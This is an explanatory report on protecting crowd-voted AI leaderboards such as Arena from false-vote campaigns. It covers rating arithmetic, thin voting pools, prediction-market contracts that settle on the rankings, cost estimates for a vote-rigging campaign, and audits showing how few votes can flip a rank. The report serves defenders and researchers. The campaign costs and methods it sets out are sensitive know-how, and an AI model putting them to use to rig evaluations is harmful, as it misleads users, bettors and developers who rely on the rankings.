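# Protecting crowd-voted AI model rankings from manipulation when votes are few

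## How votes become a ranking, and when a voting pool is thin

A crowd-voted ranking orders AI models by the choices of people who visit a website. A visitor types a question, reads the answers of two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns many thousands of these choices into a table. The best-known site is Arena, which the research organisation LMSYS opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena and which was later called LMArena. Its main table covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Separate tables cover models that search the web, write code, or make images and video. On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked 427 models for text using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

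Other sites work the same way, including Artificial Analysis and DesignArena (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *Leaderboard Hacking*) and a platform from BAAI, a research institute in Beijing (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *FlagEval-Arena*).

Anyone can vote, so a company, its admirers or its rivals can vote to move a model up or down the ranking, which affects money and reputation. Whether this works depends on how the site counts votes and how many honest votes it has.

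### From prompt to vote

A battle is one comparison of two unnamed models' answers to the same prompt. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes the steps. The voter types a prompt, and the site shows both models' answers. The voter can continue the conversation with the same pair before voting. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws a new pair for the next prompt. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed records from 2023 and 2024, in which voters had four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.

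Arena hides the models' names so that voters judge the answer rather than the brand. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, made anonymous, randomised battles the core of the design. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter cast it before seeing the names, and votes from the mode in which visitors choose the two models do not count. Hidden names also make cheating harder, because someone who wants to promote one model must first work out which answer is from that model. Arena therefore filters out votes on answers that reveal the model's identity, for example by stating its name.

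Since March 2026 Arena has converted a tenth of its ordinary chat sessions into battles, so some voters did not come to the site to judge models. Arena has counted these votes since 12 May. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena now estimates both biases along with the ratings and subtracts them.

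The site also chooses which models face each other. If it draws evenly from K models, each model appears in 2/K of battles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, put that share at about 1% when Arena had over 190 models. In practice the draw is only roughly even. Arena's published policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allows more battles for new and leading models, and the rating calculation then reweights the votes to keep the uneven draw from biasing the ratings.

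### From votes to ratings

Counting wins alone would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model one score and lets the difference between two scores set the chance that one beats the other. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

The software finds the scores that make the votes actually cast most probable. For any trial set of scores, multiplying the probability P of every observed result gives the likelihood. In practice the software minimises the sum of −log P over all votes, which gives the same scores as maximising the likelihood. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

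Adding a constant to every score changes no probability, so the site may choose any convenient scale. Arena uses the one familiar from the Elo system for chess players. A rating R is the score multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, plus a constant, which turns the formula into

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)).

A 400-point lead gives the stronger model ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means it wins 64% of the time. In November 2026, the gap between first and second place in Arena's text table was 7 points, which means the stronger model wins 51% of the time.

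A small case shows the fit at work. Models A, B and C meet in 30 battles per pair. A beats B by 20 to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and A beats C by 24 to 6, so A has 44 wins, B has 30 and C has 16. Write each model's strength as e raised to its score, so that A's chance against B is simply A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. At the maximum of the likelihood, every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, and this gives a way to solve the problem by hand:

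1. Set all three strengths to 1.
2. For each model, divide the number of battles against each opponent by the sum of the two strengths, and add up the results.
3. Divide the model's wins by that total to get its new strength, and repeat from step 2.

The first round gives strengths of 1.47, 1.00 and 0.53 for A, B and C. The second gives 1.62, 0.95 and 0.46, and further rounds settle at the proportions 4 : 2 : 1. As a check, A should win 30 × 4/6 = 20 battles against B and 30 × 4/5 = 24 against C, or 44 in total. Each doubling of strength adds 400 × log10(2), or about 120, rating points. If B is rated 1,500, A is rated 1,620 and C is rated 1,380.

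Now suppose that every pair had finished 22 to 8, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. The totals are again 44, 30 and 16, so the ratings are the same as before. Yet A's record against B alone would imply a lead of 176 points, rather than 120. A's lead over B also depends on how B did against C. A vote in a battle without A can therefore change A's position, which matters a good deal for manipulation.

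Arena did not always fit all votes at once. At its launch it used the live Elo update, in which each new result moves the two ratings and the system then forgets it:

new R(A) = R(A) + K × (result − P(A beats B)),

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. The order of votes matters here. Take two models at 1,500 and K = 32. If A wins and then loses, it ends 3 points behind B; if A loses and then wins, it ends 3 points ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit puts the two level in both cases. In December 2023 LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the change to the Bradley-Terry fit on the grounds that the site held the full history of battles and that most models do not change over time, whereas chess players do. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add that a live score never settles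 on the true rating, while a fit to all votes does when a true rating exists. The change also removed an easy target, since under live updating the most recent votes count most. People still speak of Arena's "Elo scores", but only the scale survives.

Outsiders can repeat the calculation. LMArena released its ranking code, Arena-Rank, as an open-source package, along with part of the voting data.

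### How far votes pin down a rating

A rating from a limited number of votes is an estimate, and its error follows from the formula above. When a new model meets equally strong opponents whose ratings are already known, each battle contributes p(1 − p) = 1/4 unit of statistical information about the model's score, so n battles contribute n/4. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is one over the square root of that, or 2/√n. Multiplying by 173.7 converts it to 347/√n rating points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. If one collected the same number of votes many times, 95% of such intervals would contain the true rating.

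| Battles | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15.5 | ±30 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | ±22 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | ±12 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | ±2 |

Halving the error takes four times as many votes. Separating two models that are next to each other in the ranking is harder still, because both ratings have error. In the three-model example, A's lead of 120 points over B has an interval of about ±111. For two closely matched models with n battles each, a gap of g points can be distinguished from chance only when n exceeds roughly 2 × (681/g)². A gap of 7 points therefore requires about 19,000 battles per model, and a gap of 1 point requires about 930,000.

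The rule comes fairly close to Arena's published intervals for text models but is far too optimistic for video. In a December 2025 table for prompts in one language, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) gave ±47 for a model with 179 votes, ±21 for one with 1,111 and ±16 for one with 2,850. The rule predicts ±51, ±20 and ±13. Ties narrow the real interval, because counting a tie as half a win reduces the variance, while lopsided matches, reweighting and uncertainty about the opponents widen it. In May 2026, Arena (2026) gave ±7 for a video model with 108,058 votes, where the rule predicts ±2. An operator should treat 347/√n as a quick estimate and take the interval from the actual fit.

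Arena uses the intervals to calculate a rank spread, which it prints beside the plain rank. It defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of other models whose entire interval lies above that model's interval. It defines the worst possible rank as one plus the number of other models whose upper end is above that model's lower end. In the one-language table, the leader's spread ran from 1 to 38, and 27 of the 178 models had a best possible rank of 1.

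These intervals measure only sampling error among honest voters. The formula treats a false vote like any other, so a thousand false votes move the estimate away from the truth while narrowing the interval around it.

### What makes a pool thin

A voting pool is thin when it has so few votes or voters, or such small rating gaps, that a small group can change the order of the models. This can be true of a whole ranking, a single category or a new entry. Four measures describe how thin a pool is, and a pool can be thin by some of them but not others.

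The simplest measure of how thin a voting pool is is the number of votes per model. When the order of two models is in question, the votes involving those two models matter, since a large number of votes elsewhere in the table does little to separate them.

The number of distinct voters matters because one person's votes resemble each other. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of votes by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of votes per voter and r is the correlation between two votes by the same voter. If 30 people cast 100 votes each on a model and r is only 0.05, their 3,000 votes carry as much information as 504 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 6.3 points to 15.5. Arena tells visitors that they may vote as often as they like, so the number of votes is a poor guide to the number of voters. Arena's guide to its tables (2026) lists columns for rank,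 rank spread, score, votes and price, but none for voters. The public log of 1.8 million battles up to August 2024 includes a code for each voter, but Chen and colleagues explain that the code comes from the network address. One person with several addresses therefore appears as several voters, while everyone in an office that shares an address appears as one.

The rating gap between a model and the next one determines how far a group must shift ratings to change their order. This gap can be small even when there are many votes. In November 2026, Arena (2026) counted over three million votes on prompts about software and IT services, and the top two models were 1 point apart.

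A model's share of battles determines how often anyone, honest or not, can vote on it. If a model appears in 1% of battles, a person who wants to vote only on that model must go through about a hundred battles for each chance. If a site draws evenly from 23 models, that chance comes every eleven or twelve battles. A high share also brings in honest votes faster, so the share means little unless the volume of honest traffic is also known.

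### Why a large site has thin pools

Arena's nine million text votes go back to 2023, and many of them concern models such as Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B, which now rank near the bottom of the table. A battle between two old models adds almost no information about the leaders, most of which are recent. Gemini 4 Argon, second in the text table on 22 November 2026, had entered it on 30 September, and Arena added models to that table on five separate days between 2 and 22 October.

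Every new model starts without votes. Arena lists a public model once its rating has stabilised, after at least 1,000 votes and usually more, and labels the score "preliminary" if the votes predate the model's release. At 1,000 votes the interval is about ±22 points, while only 34 points separate first place from fifteenth in the text table. This shortage of votes is temporary. In February 2026 an Anthropic model led Arena's search table with 3,607 votes (Arena, 2026). By 26 March the Anthropic model at the top of the table had 16,183 votes and a rating 1 point lower (Arena, 2026).

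Categories split the same votes into smaller pools, which can stay thin. Arena's "expert" category contains 5.5% of prompts, so a model with 3,000 votes overall would have about 165 there, which gives an interval of ±53 points. The 1,000-vote minimum evidently does not apply within categories, because most models in the one-language table had fewer votes than that. In one professional category, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) ranked a model third with 290 votes.

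Tasks other than text need their own votes. In March 2026, the top two video models in Arena (2026) were both from Google and 3 points apart, each with fewer than 6,000 votes and an interval of about ±15 points. By May, two new models had passed both, and the one in second place had 6,266 votes.

| Ranking | Date | Total votes | Models | Votes on first-placed model | Gap to second (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
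| Arena, text | 22 Nov 2026 | 9,241,799 | 427 | not shown | 7 |
| Arena, software and IT prompts | 22 Nov 2026 | 3,086,586 | 427 | not shown | 1 |
| Arena, text-to-video | 12 May 2026 | 420,893 | 39 | 22,185 | 22 |
| Arena, search | 26 Mar 2026 | 335,858 | 23 | 16,183 | 35 |
| LMArena, one professional category | 23 Dec 2025 | 241,145 | 261 | 1,030 | 8 |
| LMArena, one language | 21 Dec 2025 | 52,096 | 178 | 179 | 1 |

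The search table has a thirtieth as many votes as the text table, but its first place is much safer because its leader was well ahead. The one-language table has few votes and a narrow lead.

### False, careless and unusual votes

A false vote is one cast to influence the ranking, regardless of how good the answers are. Two other kinds of vote can look similar in the data but need different treatment.

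If careless voters click at random without reading, they shrink the gaps between models but don't change their expected order. For example, if a fifth of all votes are random, a model that should win 64% of its battles wins 61%, and its lead shrinks from 100 points to 79. Always clicking on the left does equally little harm as long as the site places the two answers at random. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, with the stated aim of excluding arbitrary votes. Carelessness does matter in a thin pool, because random votes by a few people may happen to favour one model.

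Some honest voters want something different from the majority. A person may prefer short answers, or write in a language that most models handle badly, and so repeatedly disagree with other voters. Those votes carry information about how well the models serve that person, and if a site deletes them, its ranking reflects only the majority's preferences.

Honest voting also changes over time. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models and found that the share of "both are bad" verdicts on a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became stricter, and newcomers were stricter from their first vote. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat, so voters had raised their standards without changing their preferences. A filter that treated a rise in harsh verdicts as a sign of manipulation would have excluded ordinary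 users.

The site records each vote but not the reason for it. If a paid supporter votes for the favoured model in a battle it deserved to win, the log entry looks the same as an honest visitor's.

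## Who gains from moving a rank, and how much

A log of votes does not show why people voted, so an operator has to work out who has a reason to cheat and how much a changed rank is worth to them. Model developers have an obvious reason. AInauten's *The leaderboard “you can’t game,” funded by the companies it ranks* describes Arena's table as an influence on funding decisions, product launches and publicity, though it gives no figures. Meta even tuned its Llama 4 Maverick model for the leaderboard. Surge AI, which sells training data and is a harsh critic of Arena, uses this example to criticize the whole system.

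Investors and employees who own part of a developer gain if a high rank raises the developer's value. Fans get only the satisfaction of their favourite winning, but they may vote without pay, which makes them cheap to recruit. Rivals gain as much from a competitor's fall as from their own rise, since a rank is relative. The value of a rank to any of these groups is not public.

For bettors, the sums involved are on record. A bettor needs no connection to the developer whose model changes rank. The new rank has to hold only until the bet pays out, whereas a developer wants it to last at least through a launch.

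### Contracts that pay out from Arena's table

Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, websites where people trade contracts on future events. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 20 cents implies a 20% chance. Both sites offer contracts on which AI model will be best at the end of the month, and use Arena's text leaderboard to decide the winner. Polymarket was doing this by January 2025. Mousterou (2025) noted that its traders gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance of winning that month, and asked whether the leaderboard's policy allowed it to be used this way.

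DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) sets out the terms for December 2026:

| Term | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| What the contract names | A company | A single model |
| Time of the check, 31 December | Noon, US Eastern time | 10 a.m., US Eastern time |
| What decides first place | Rank column | Rank (UB) |
| If two are level | Higher Arena score, including unrounded digits, then alphabetical order of companies | Higher Arena score, then more votes, then earlier release |
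| Style control | Removed | Removed |

Style control is Arena's adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of answers. Contracts have varied in whether they use the table with style control on or off. Polymarket Explorer shows that the October 2025 contract used the table "set to default (style control on)". An operator who watches only the default table could therefore miss a campaign aimed at the other one.

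The tie rules matter because Rank (UB) is a model's best possible rank, so several models can share first place. Kalshi breaks that tie by score, so a one-point lead wins the whole bet even if the two models can't be told apart from the votes. Polymarket's October 2025 rule broke ties in score alphabetically, so a bettor on Google needed Google only to match xAI's score.

The Kalshi rules also protect a bettor from later corrections. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* states that "Revisions to the Underlying made after Expiration will not be accounted for". The exchange may review an outcome before it pays, but it normally settles no later than the following day. Kalshi's *TOPAI* terms cover companies, and the exchange checks the table every morning until a given date. A bet on a company wins if the company is alone in first place on any one of those mornings. A tie does not pay, so people betting against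 a company need only bring a second model level with the leader, not overtake it.

From August 2025 to October 2026, the monthly contracts had a combined volume of about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi, by DeFi Rate's figures. Polymarket's busiest month was December 2025, at $36.3 million. Trading has fallen since the spring:

| Month, 2026 | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume |
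|---|---|---|
| May | $11.9 million | $905,000 |
| June | $22.3 million | $56,000 |
| July | $8.2 million | $1,689,000 |
| August | $3.3 million | $155,000 |
| September | $4.2 million | $254,000 |
| October | $4.2 million | $97,000 |

These figures overstate the money a manipulator could win. The same contract may change hands many times, and the Kalshi figures count it at its $1 face value each time, whatever the buyer paid. In December 2025, Polymarket's contract on "Company B", a placeholder for a company it might name later, reached a volume of $447,000. Polymarket Explorer lists late trades in it at a tenth of a cent a share, including 16,000 shares for $16.

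Some smaller bets depend on fewer votes than bets on first place do. Accrue's *Will Company E have the third-best AI model* records a Polymarket contract on third place in February 2026. Four other contracts asked whether the next Claude Mythos model would enter the table with a score of at least 1,520, 1,530, 1,540 or 1,550. Their combined volume was about $500,000, according to Polymarket Explorer, and the score fell between 1,530 and 1,540. The 10-point gaps between thresholds are much smaller than a new model's confidence interval, so the result is largely up to chance, or to anyone who can add a few votes.

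### The Reddit account of 2025 and later cases

Around March 2025, an anonymous Reddit user wrote that they had voted on the arena to win bets on its ranking. The poster described the method in detail and argued that others must be doing the same, "Especially companies like Google". Readers put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000, with the larger sum coming from two betting markets. The poster's own account does not establish that the votes counted or decided either bet, and someone who bets on the likely winner can make money without influencing the ranking.

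Some readers admired the scheme, and one said it proved the ranking was inaccurate. Another called it unethical and thought the poster should have alerted researchers as soon as the first attempts went undetected. An account in the name of Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, denied that the company did anything like this.

LMArena replied that a Python script would not be enough to get past its protections, and that an attacker might not notice the site filtering out their votes. It also said it would release a test showing that such an attack fails. One commenter pointed out that LMArena had not said it caught these particular votes, although the post gave plenty of detail for finding them. Another said the post was taken down at LMArena's request. Silent filtering makes sense as a defence because it denies attackers feedback, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell a blocked attack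 from a successful one.

Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target?*, from a company that sells protection against bots, describes a later and better-documented case involving a music chart. In June 2026, Kalshi traders gave the singer Malcolm Todd about a 2.5% chance of a number-one song on Spotify's US chart before the month ended. His song "Earrings" then briefly reached the top, and Kalshi paid out. People who had bought the contract could have made around 20 times their money. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Here too, nobody has shown that a bettor arranged the streams, and there is no evidence that Todd or his team took part. Castle names Arena as another possible target but reports no campaign against it.

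A suspicious winning bet may come from inside information rather than false votes. The Information reported that four Polymarket accounts made over $13,000 between them in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th. The same month, Edelstein (2025) described a trader who made over $1 million in a day on Google's list of most-searched people. Observers suspected inside information in both cases. An employee who knows that a strong model is about to enter Arena's rankings has the same advantage.

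### How a small market can decide a large bet

Economists call this kind of scheme settlement manipulation. A cash-settled futures contract pays according to a market price at a fixed time, with no delivery. In Kumar and Seppi's (1992) model, a trader first takes a position in such contracts and then trades the underlying asset to move the price that settles them. The second trade may lose money, because the trader's own buying raises the price they pay. The scheme is profitable if the contracts gain more than that trade loses. Other holders of the contracts, who don't know the plan, bear the cost.

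Researchers have since found distorted prices at settlement in several markets. Griffin and Shams (2018) studied the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US shares, whose settlement value comes from the prices of share-index options. The most detailed evidence comes from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), which examined a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price ends a five-minute window no lower than it began. A public blockchain records every trade in the contract.

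After the contract opened in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each settlement. The jump was 3.9 times as large when the bet was close to even, which is when a push is most likely to matter. In those close cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which is expected if traders were pushing the price rather than acting on news. The study classed the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. In those windows, a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the push ran against it, compared with 1% of the time in normal windows.

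Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts, about one in 300 of those trading the contract, that made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the rest. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds, and the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. A second group of accounts made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in an equal period after it. Because the accounts were chosen for their profits, they include some lucky traders, which exaggerates the fall. The change in the trading pattern does not depend on how the accounts were chosen, so the finding that averaging works is more certain than the exact sums.

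Averaging would help Arena less than it helps with Bitcoin prices, because a push on the Bitcoin price starts to fade within seconds, while a false vote stays in the Bradley-Terry fit until someone removes it. An attacker could vote in the first week of the month, and those votes would still count in an average over the final hour of the last day. Extra time before settlement helps only if the site uses it to find false votes.

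### The arithmetic of a false-vote campaign

Suppose a bettor holds contracts that will pay N dollars if a certain model finishes first. The chance of that is p0 without false votes and p1 with them, and the votes cost C dollars. If the bettor bought at a fair price, meaning p0 dollars per contract, then

expected profit = N × (p1 − p0) − C.

N is the stake in the sense of the full payout. The amount the bettor paid is smaller, N × p0.

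If N is 25,000 contracts, the level at which Kalshi reserves the right to question a holder of its company contract, the position costs $5,000 at 20 cents per contract. If false votes raise the chance of winning from 20% to 70%, as in Castle's illustration, the expected payout rises by 25,000 × $0.50 = $12,500. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, 2025) gives a rough figure of a thousand votes, based on an offline simulation of a poorly protected site. At $1 per vote, the campaign would cost $1,000, leaving an expected profit of $11,500.

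The bettor would still have a 30% chance of losing $6,000 and a 70% chance of gaining $19,000. The campaign breaks even at $12.50 a vote. If the site's filters discard nine votes in ten, the bettor needs 10,000 votes for the same effect, and the break-even price falls to $1.25. The section "Making false votes expensive" covers what accounts and votes actually cost.

Buying also raises the price. If the bettor pays 30 cents on average instead of 20, the profit drops to $9,000, so a market with few sellers limits how much a manipulator can stake. But someone who holds contracts on both sites, and on third place as well, can collect on several bets while paying for the votes only once. Castle notes that an attacker can also keep accounts for later months, which spreads their cost.

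Close races are the most attractive to attackers. On 24 November 2026, Polymarket traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of winning the month, and three Google models held the top three places. Making a Google win certain would have added only $688 to the expected payout on 25,000 Google contracts. A bet on Anthropic, at 1.45%, had far more to gain, but an attacker would have had to lift one of Anthropic's models above all three of Google's. An operator has more reason to worry when two companies are almost level, the contract has plenty of buyers and sellers, and the ranking will soon be checked.

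### Whether manipulation corrects itself

Many economists have argued that manipulated prices soon recover. In a model by Hanson and Oprea (2009), traders can profit by trading against a price that a manipulator has distorted, so they have more reason to seek information, and the price may even become more accurate. Dai and colleagues also point to laboratory markets in which other traders took biased orders into account, and to historical attempts at manipulation whose effects soon faded.

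Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested the idea on 817 markets at Manifold, a site whose play money users could turn into charitable donations. For each market, they randomly chose whether to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone. No bet cost more than about $2. Traders had undone 25% of the initial 10-point gap between the raised and lowered groups after a week, 31% after 30 days and 44% after 60 days.

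Prices recovered by 33% in a week in markets with an above-median number of traders and by 17% in the others, though the evidence for a difference was fairly weak (p = 0.056). The recovery was 47% in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave traders an independent estimate, and 23% in the rest. A follow-up with 110 markets in a currency exchangeable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

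These findings weaken the claim that markets, especially small ones, reliably correct themselves. The shifts were also modest, so other traders may have found them plausible. Even a full recovery after a month would not help anyone whose bet settled on the first day.

Arena's ratings lack even this partial correction. A trader can profit by betting against a wrong price, but a voter earns nothing for helping to correct a wrong rating. Deliberate correction is also difficult because the models' names are hidden, so an honest voter does not know which answer comes from the overrated model. Every vote starts with the same weight, so a well-informed voter cannot make theirs count for more. Betting against the inflated model on Polymarket changes the odds there but not Arena's rating.

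Honest votes dilute false ones. Suppose a model has 3,000 honest votes against opponents of equal strength, and someone adds 100 false wins. Its rating rises by about 11 points. Another 3,000 honest votes reduce the error to about 6 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 35,000 votes in total. Arena gives leading models more battles, so a model that false votes have pushed towards the top collects honest votes faster. Even so, many models will have lost their commercial importance before they collect 35,000 votes.

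Arena's voters don't know which models they are comparing, so an inflated rating has little chance to persuade them. Traders in a market can see a false price and be influenced by it. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a false price lasted longer when traders took it as evidence and adjusted their beliefs, and the price did not recover at all when they adopted it completely.

Bettors on the opposing side most closely resemble the traders in Hanson and Oprea's model. They could lose money because of false votes, so they have a reason to report them before the check. They also have a reason to cast false votes themselves, and if both sides do so, the rank depends on which side gets more false votes past the filters.

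## Measuring how few votes a rank depends on

The margin in votes is the smallest number of votes that someone would have to remove, add or reverse to change a stated result, such as which model is first. The number of false votes a manipulator needs depends on this margin, which can't be worked out from the rating gap alone. A 7-point lead may have a margin of about 20 votes if both models are new, or several hundred if they have been in the table for months.

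Nobody can find the margin by trying every combination. As MIT News reported in *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), there are more than 10^194 ways to choose 57 votes from 57,000. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that takes minutes on a personal computer. (Jenny Huang of MIT is not the Huang who wrote *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*.)

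### The influence of one vote

A vote's influence is the rate at which the scores change as its weight in the fit increases. Every vote normally has a weight of 1, and removing a vote sets its weight to 0. Two quantities determine the influence, and both come from the loss, the sum of −log P that the fit minimises.

The gradient g of a vote describes how that vote's −log P changes with each model's score. If model i beat model j, and the fit gave i a chance p of winning, the gradient is −(1 − p) for i, +(1 − p) for j and 0 for every other model. The vote's surprise is 1 − p, which is close to 0 for an expected result and close to 1 for an upset.

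The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. It measures how steeply the loss rises when the scores move away from their best values, and so how firmly all the votes together hold the scores in place. The influence of the vote on the scores is then

influence = −H⁻¹ g,

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. Subtracting the influence on one model's score from the influence on another's gives the influence on the gap between them.

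The audit uses these numbers as follows:

1. Fit the ratings to all votes.
2. Pair the leader with each other model, starting with the closest. To test a top five, pair each model in it with each model outside it.
3. Calculate every vote's influence on the gap between the two models, including votes on other models.
4. Sort the votes and pick the ones whose removal would shrink the gap most.
5. Remove them, fit the ratings again and check whether the order has changed.

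Repeating the last two steps with one vote, then two, and so on gives an estimate of the margin. The second fit rules out false alarms because it shows whether the order changes. The audit can still miss a smaller set of votes that would change the order, because several votes may have a large effect together even if none stands out alone. Statisticians call this problem masking.

### An example with three models

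Suppose each pair of models among A, B and C meets in 90 battles. A beats B by 50 to 40, A beats C by 75 to 15, and B beats C by 72 to 18. Strengths of 5 : 4 : 1 fit these results exactly, so A leads B by 400 × log10(5/4), or 38.8 points.

If C's score stays at zero, the matrices for A and B are

H = [34.7, −22.2; −22.2, 36.6] and H⁻¹ = [0.0471, 0.0286; 0.0286, 0.0446],

with a semicolon between rows. The 22.2 is 90 × 5/9 × 4/9, the information from battles between A and B. The 34.7 adds 90 × 5/6 × 1/6 for A's battles with C.

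Take one of A's wins over B. Its surprise is 1 − 5/9 = 4/9, so its gradient is −4/9 for A and +4/9 for B. Multiplying by −H⁻¹ gives +0.0082 for A and −0.0071 for B. The vote therefore adds 0.0154 to the gap in scores, or 2.7 rating points, and removing it takes about that much away. The same calculation covers the other five kinds of vote:

| Vote | Number of votes | Surprise | Effect of removing one on A's lead (points) |
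|---|---|---|---|
| A beat B | 50 | 0.44 | −2.7 |
| B beat A | 40 | 0.56 | +3.3 |
| A beat C | 75 | 0.17 | −0.5 |
| C beat A | 15 | 0.83 | +2.7 |
| B beat C | 72 | 0.20 | +0.6 |
| C beat B | 18 | 0.80 | −2.2 |

A's wins over B come first in the sorted list. C's wins over B are close behind, although A took no part in them, because each was an upset that lowered B's score.

Dividing 38.8 by 2.67 gives 14.5, so an estimated 15 removals will put B ahead. Refitting shows that 14 are enough. Counting wins by hand confirms this. A and B have each met C 90 times, so the one with more total wins must have the higher rating. A has 125 wins and B has 112, so removing 13 of A's wins over B makes them level, and removing a 14th puts B ahead.

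Reversing one of A's wins over B shifts the gap by 2.7 + 3.3 = 6.0 points. By this estimate, seven reversals would put B ahead, and the new totals of 118 and 119 wins confirm it. The estimate for adding new wins by B over A is 12, but the second fit shows that 14 are needed. These estimates can be wrong because they treat each vote's influence as fixed, when it changes as other votes are added or removed.

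### Two votes in 57,477

Huang's team ran the audit on nine datasets. The best known, Arena 55k, is a public sample of 57,477 votes on 64 models from Arena's early period. Others cover Arena's leaderboards for image questions, web search and web development, and one replaces the human voters with a language model. In MT-bench, 58 experts, mostly graduate students, compared answers to carefully written questions. Basketball and tennis results provided a comparison from outside AI.

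Removing two votes from Arena 55k put GPT-4-0125-preview ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview, another version of the same OpenAI model. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model. One voter asked how to package Python code and preferred Vicuna-13b's answer, and another asked for C++ project ideas and preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B's. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to a later model, GPT-5.1, it rated GPT-4's answer as clearly better both times. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher on the study, told MIT News that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

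Changing which models were in the top three took 29 vote removals. Changing the top five took three, and changing the top ten or the top twenty took one. Every removed vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places. Votes on other models also shift ratings, which makes any-pair voting possible, but the audit found no small set of those votes that could change these results on their own.

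A team at the University of Waterloo then extended the method to adding and reversing votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested seven of the same datasets and allowed changes of up to 5% of the votes. The table shows how many changes each team needed to replace the first-placed model, or team or player in the sports data:

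| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed (MIT) | Removed (Waterloo) | Reversed (Waterloo) | Added (Waterloo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena 55k | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, votes by a language model | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 28 | 50 | 25 | no change found |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | no change found |
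| MT-bench, experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | no change found |
| MT-bench, votes by a language model | 2,400 | 40 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Basketball (NBA) | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| Tennis (ATP) | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

MT-bench with expert voters has a seventeenth as many votes as Arena 55k, yet the MIT team had to remove 46 times as many votes from it. Both teams attribute this to the expert voters. The MIT team also credits the quality of the questions, which test reasoning and mathematics and produced fewer ties, while the Waterloo team points to the dataset's smaller size. Neither team tested these explanations separately. The leader was also further ahead on MT-bench, and a wider lead takes more removals to overturn, whoever is voting. In an earlier version of the MIT paper that left out ties, the first-placed model won 63% of its battles against the runner-up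 on MT-bench and 55% on Arena 55k.

Rankings marked "no change found" for additions may still be vulnerable to false votes. The Waterloo search appears to add each possible pairing only once per outcome, whereas real voters can meet the same pair many times. This limit leaves few useful additions when there are few models. That would explain why the search found no change for Vision Arena, WebDev Arena and MT-bench, which have far fewer models than Arena 55k.

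### Why the teams disagree

The treatment of ties doesn't seem to explain the difference between the counts of two and five. Both counts come from fits that include ties, and both teams count a tie as one win for each model and a decisive vote as two wins for the winner. The counts also differ for basketball, which has no ties. Leaving ties out can still change the results, including which model leads. When the MIT team did so, GPT-4-0125-preview was first on Arena 55k, and displacing it required removing nine of the remaining 39,716 votes.

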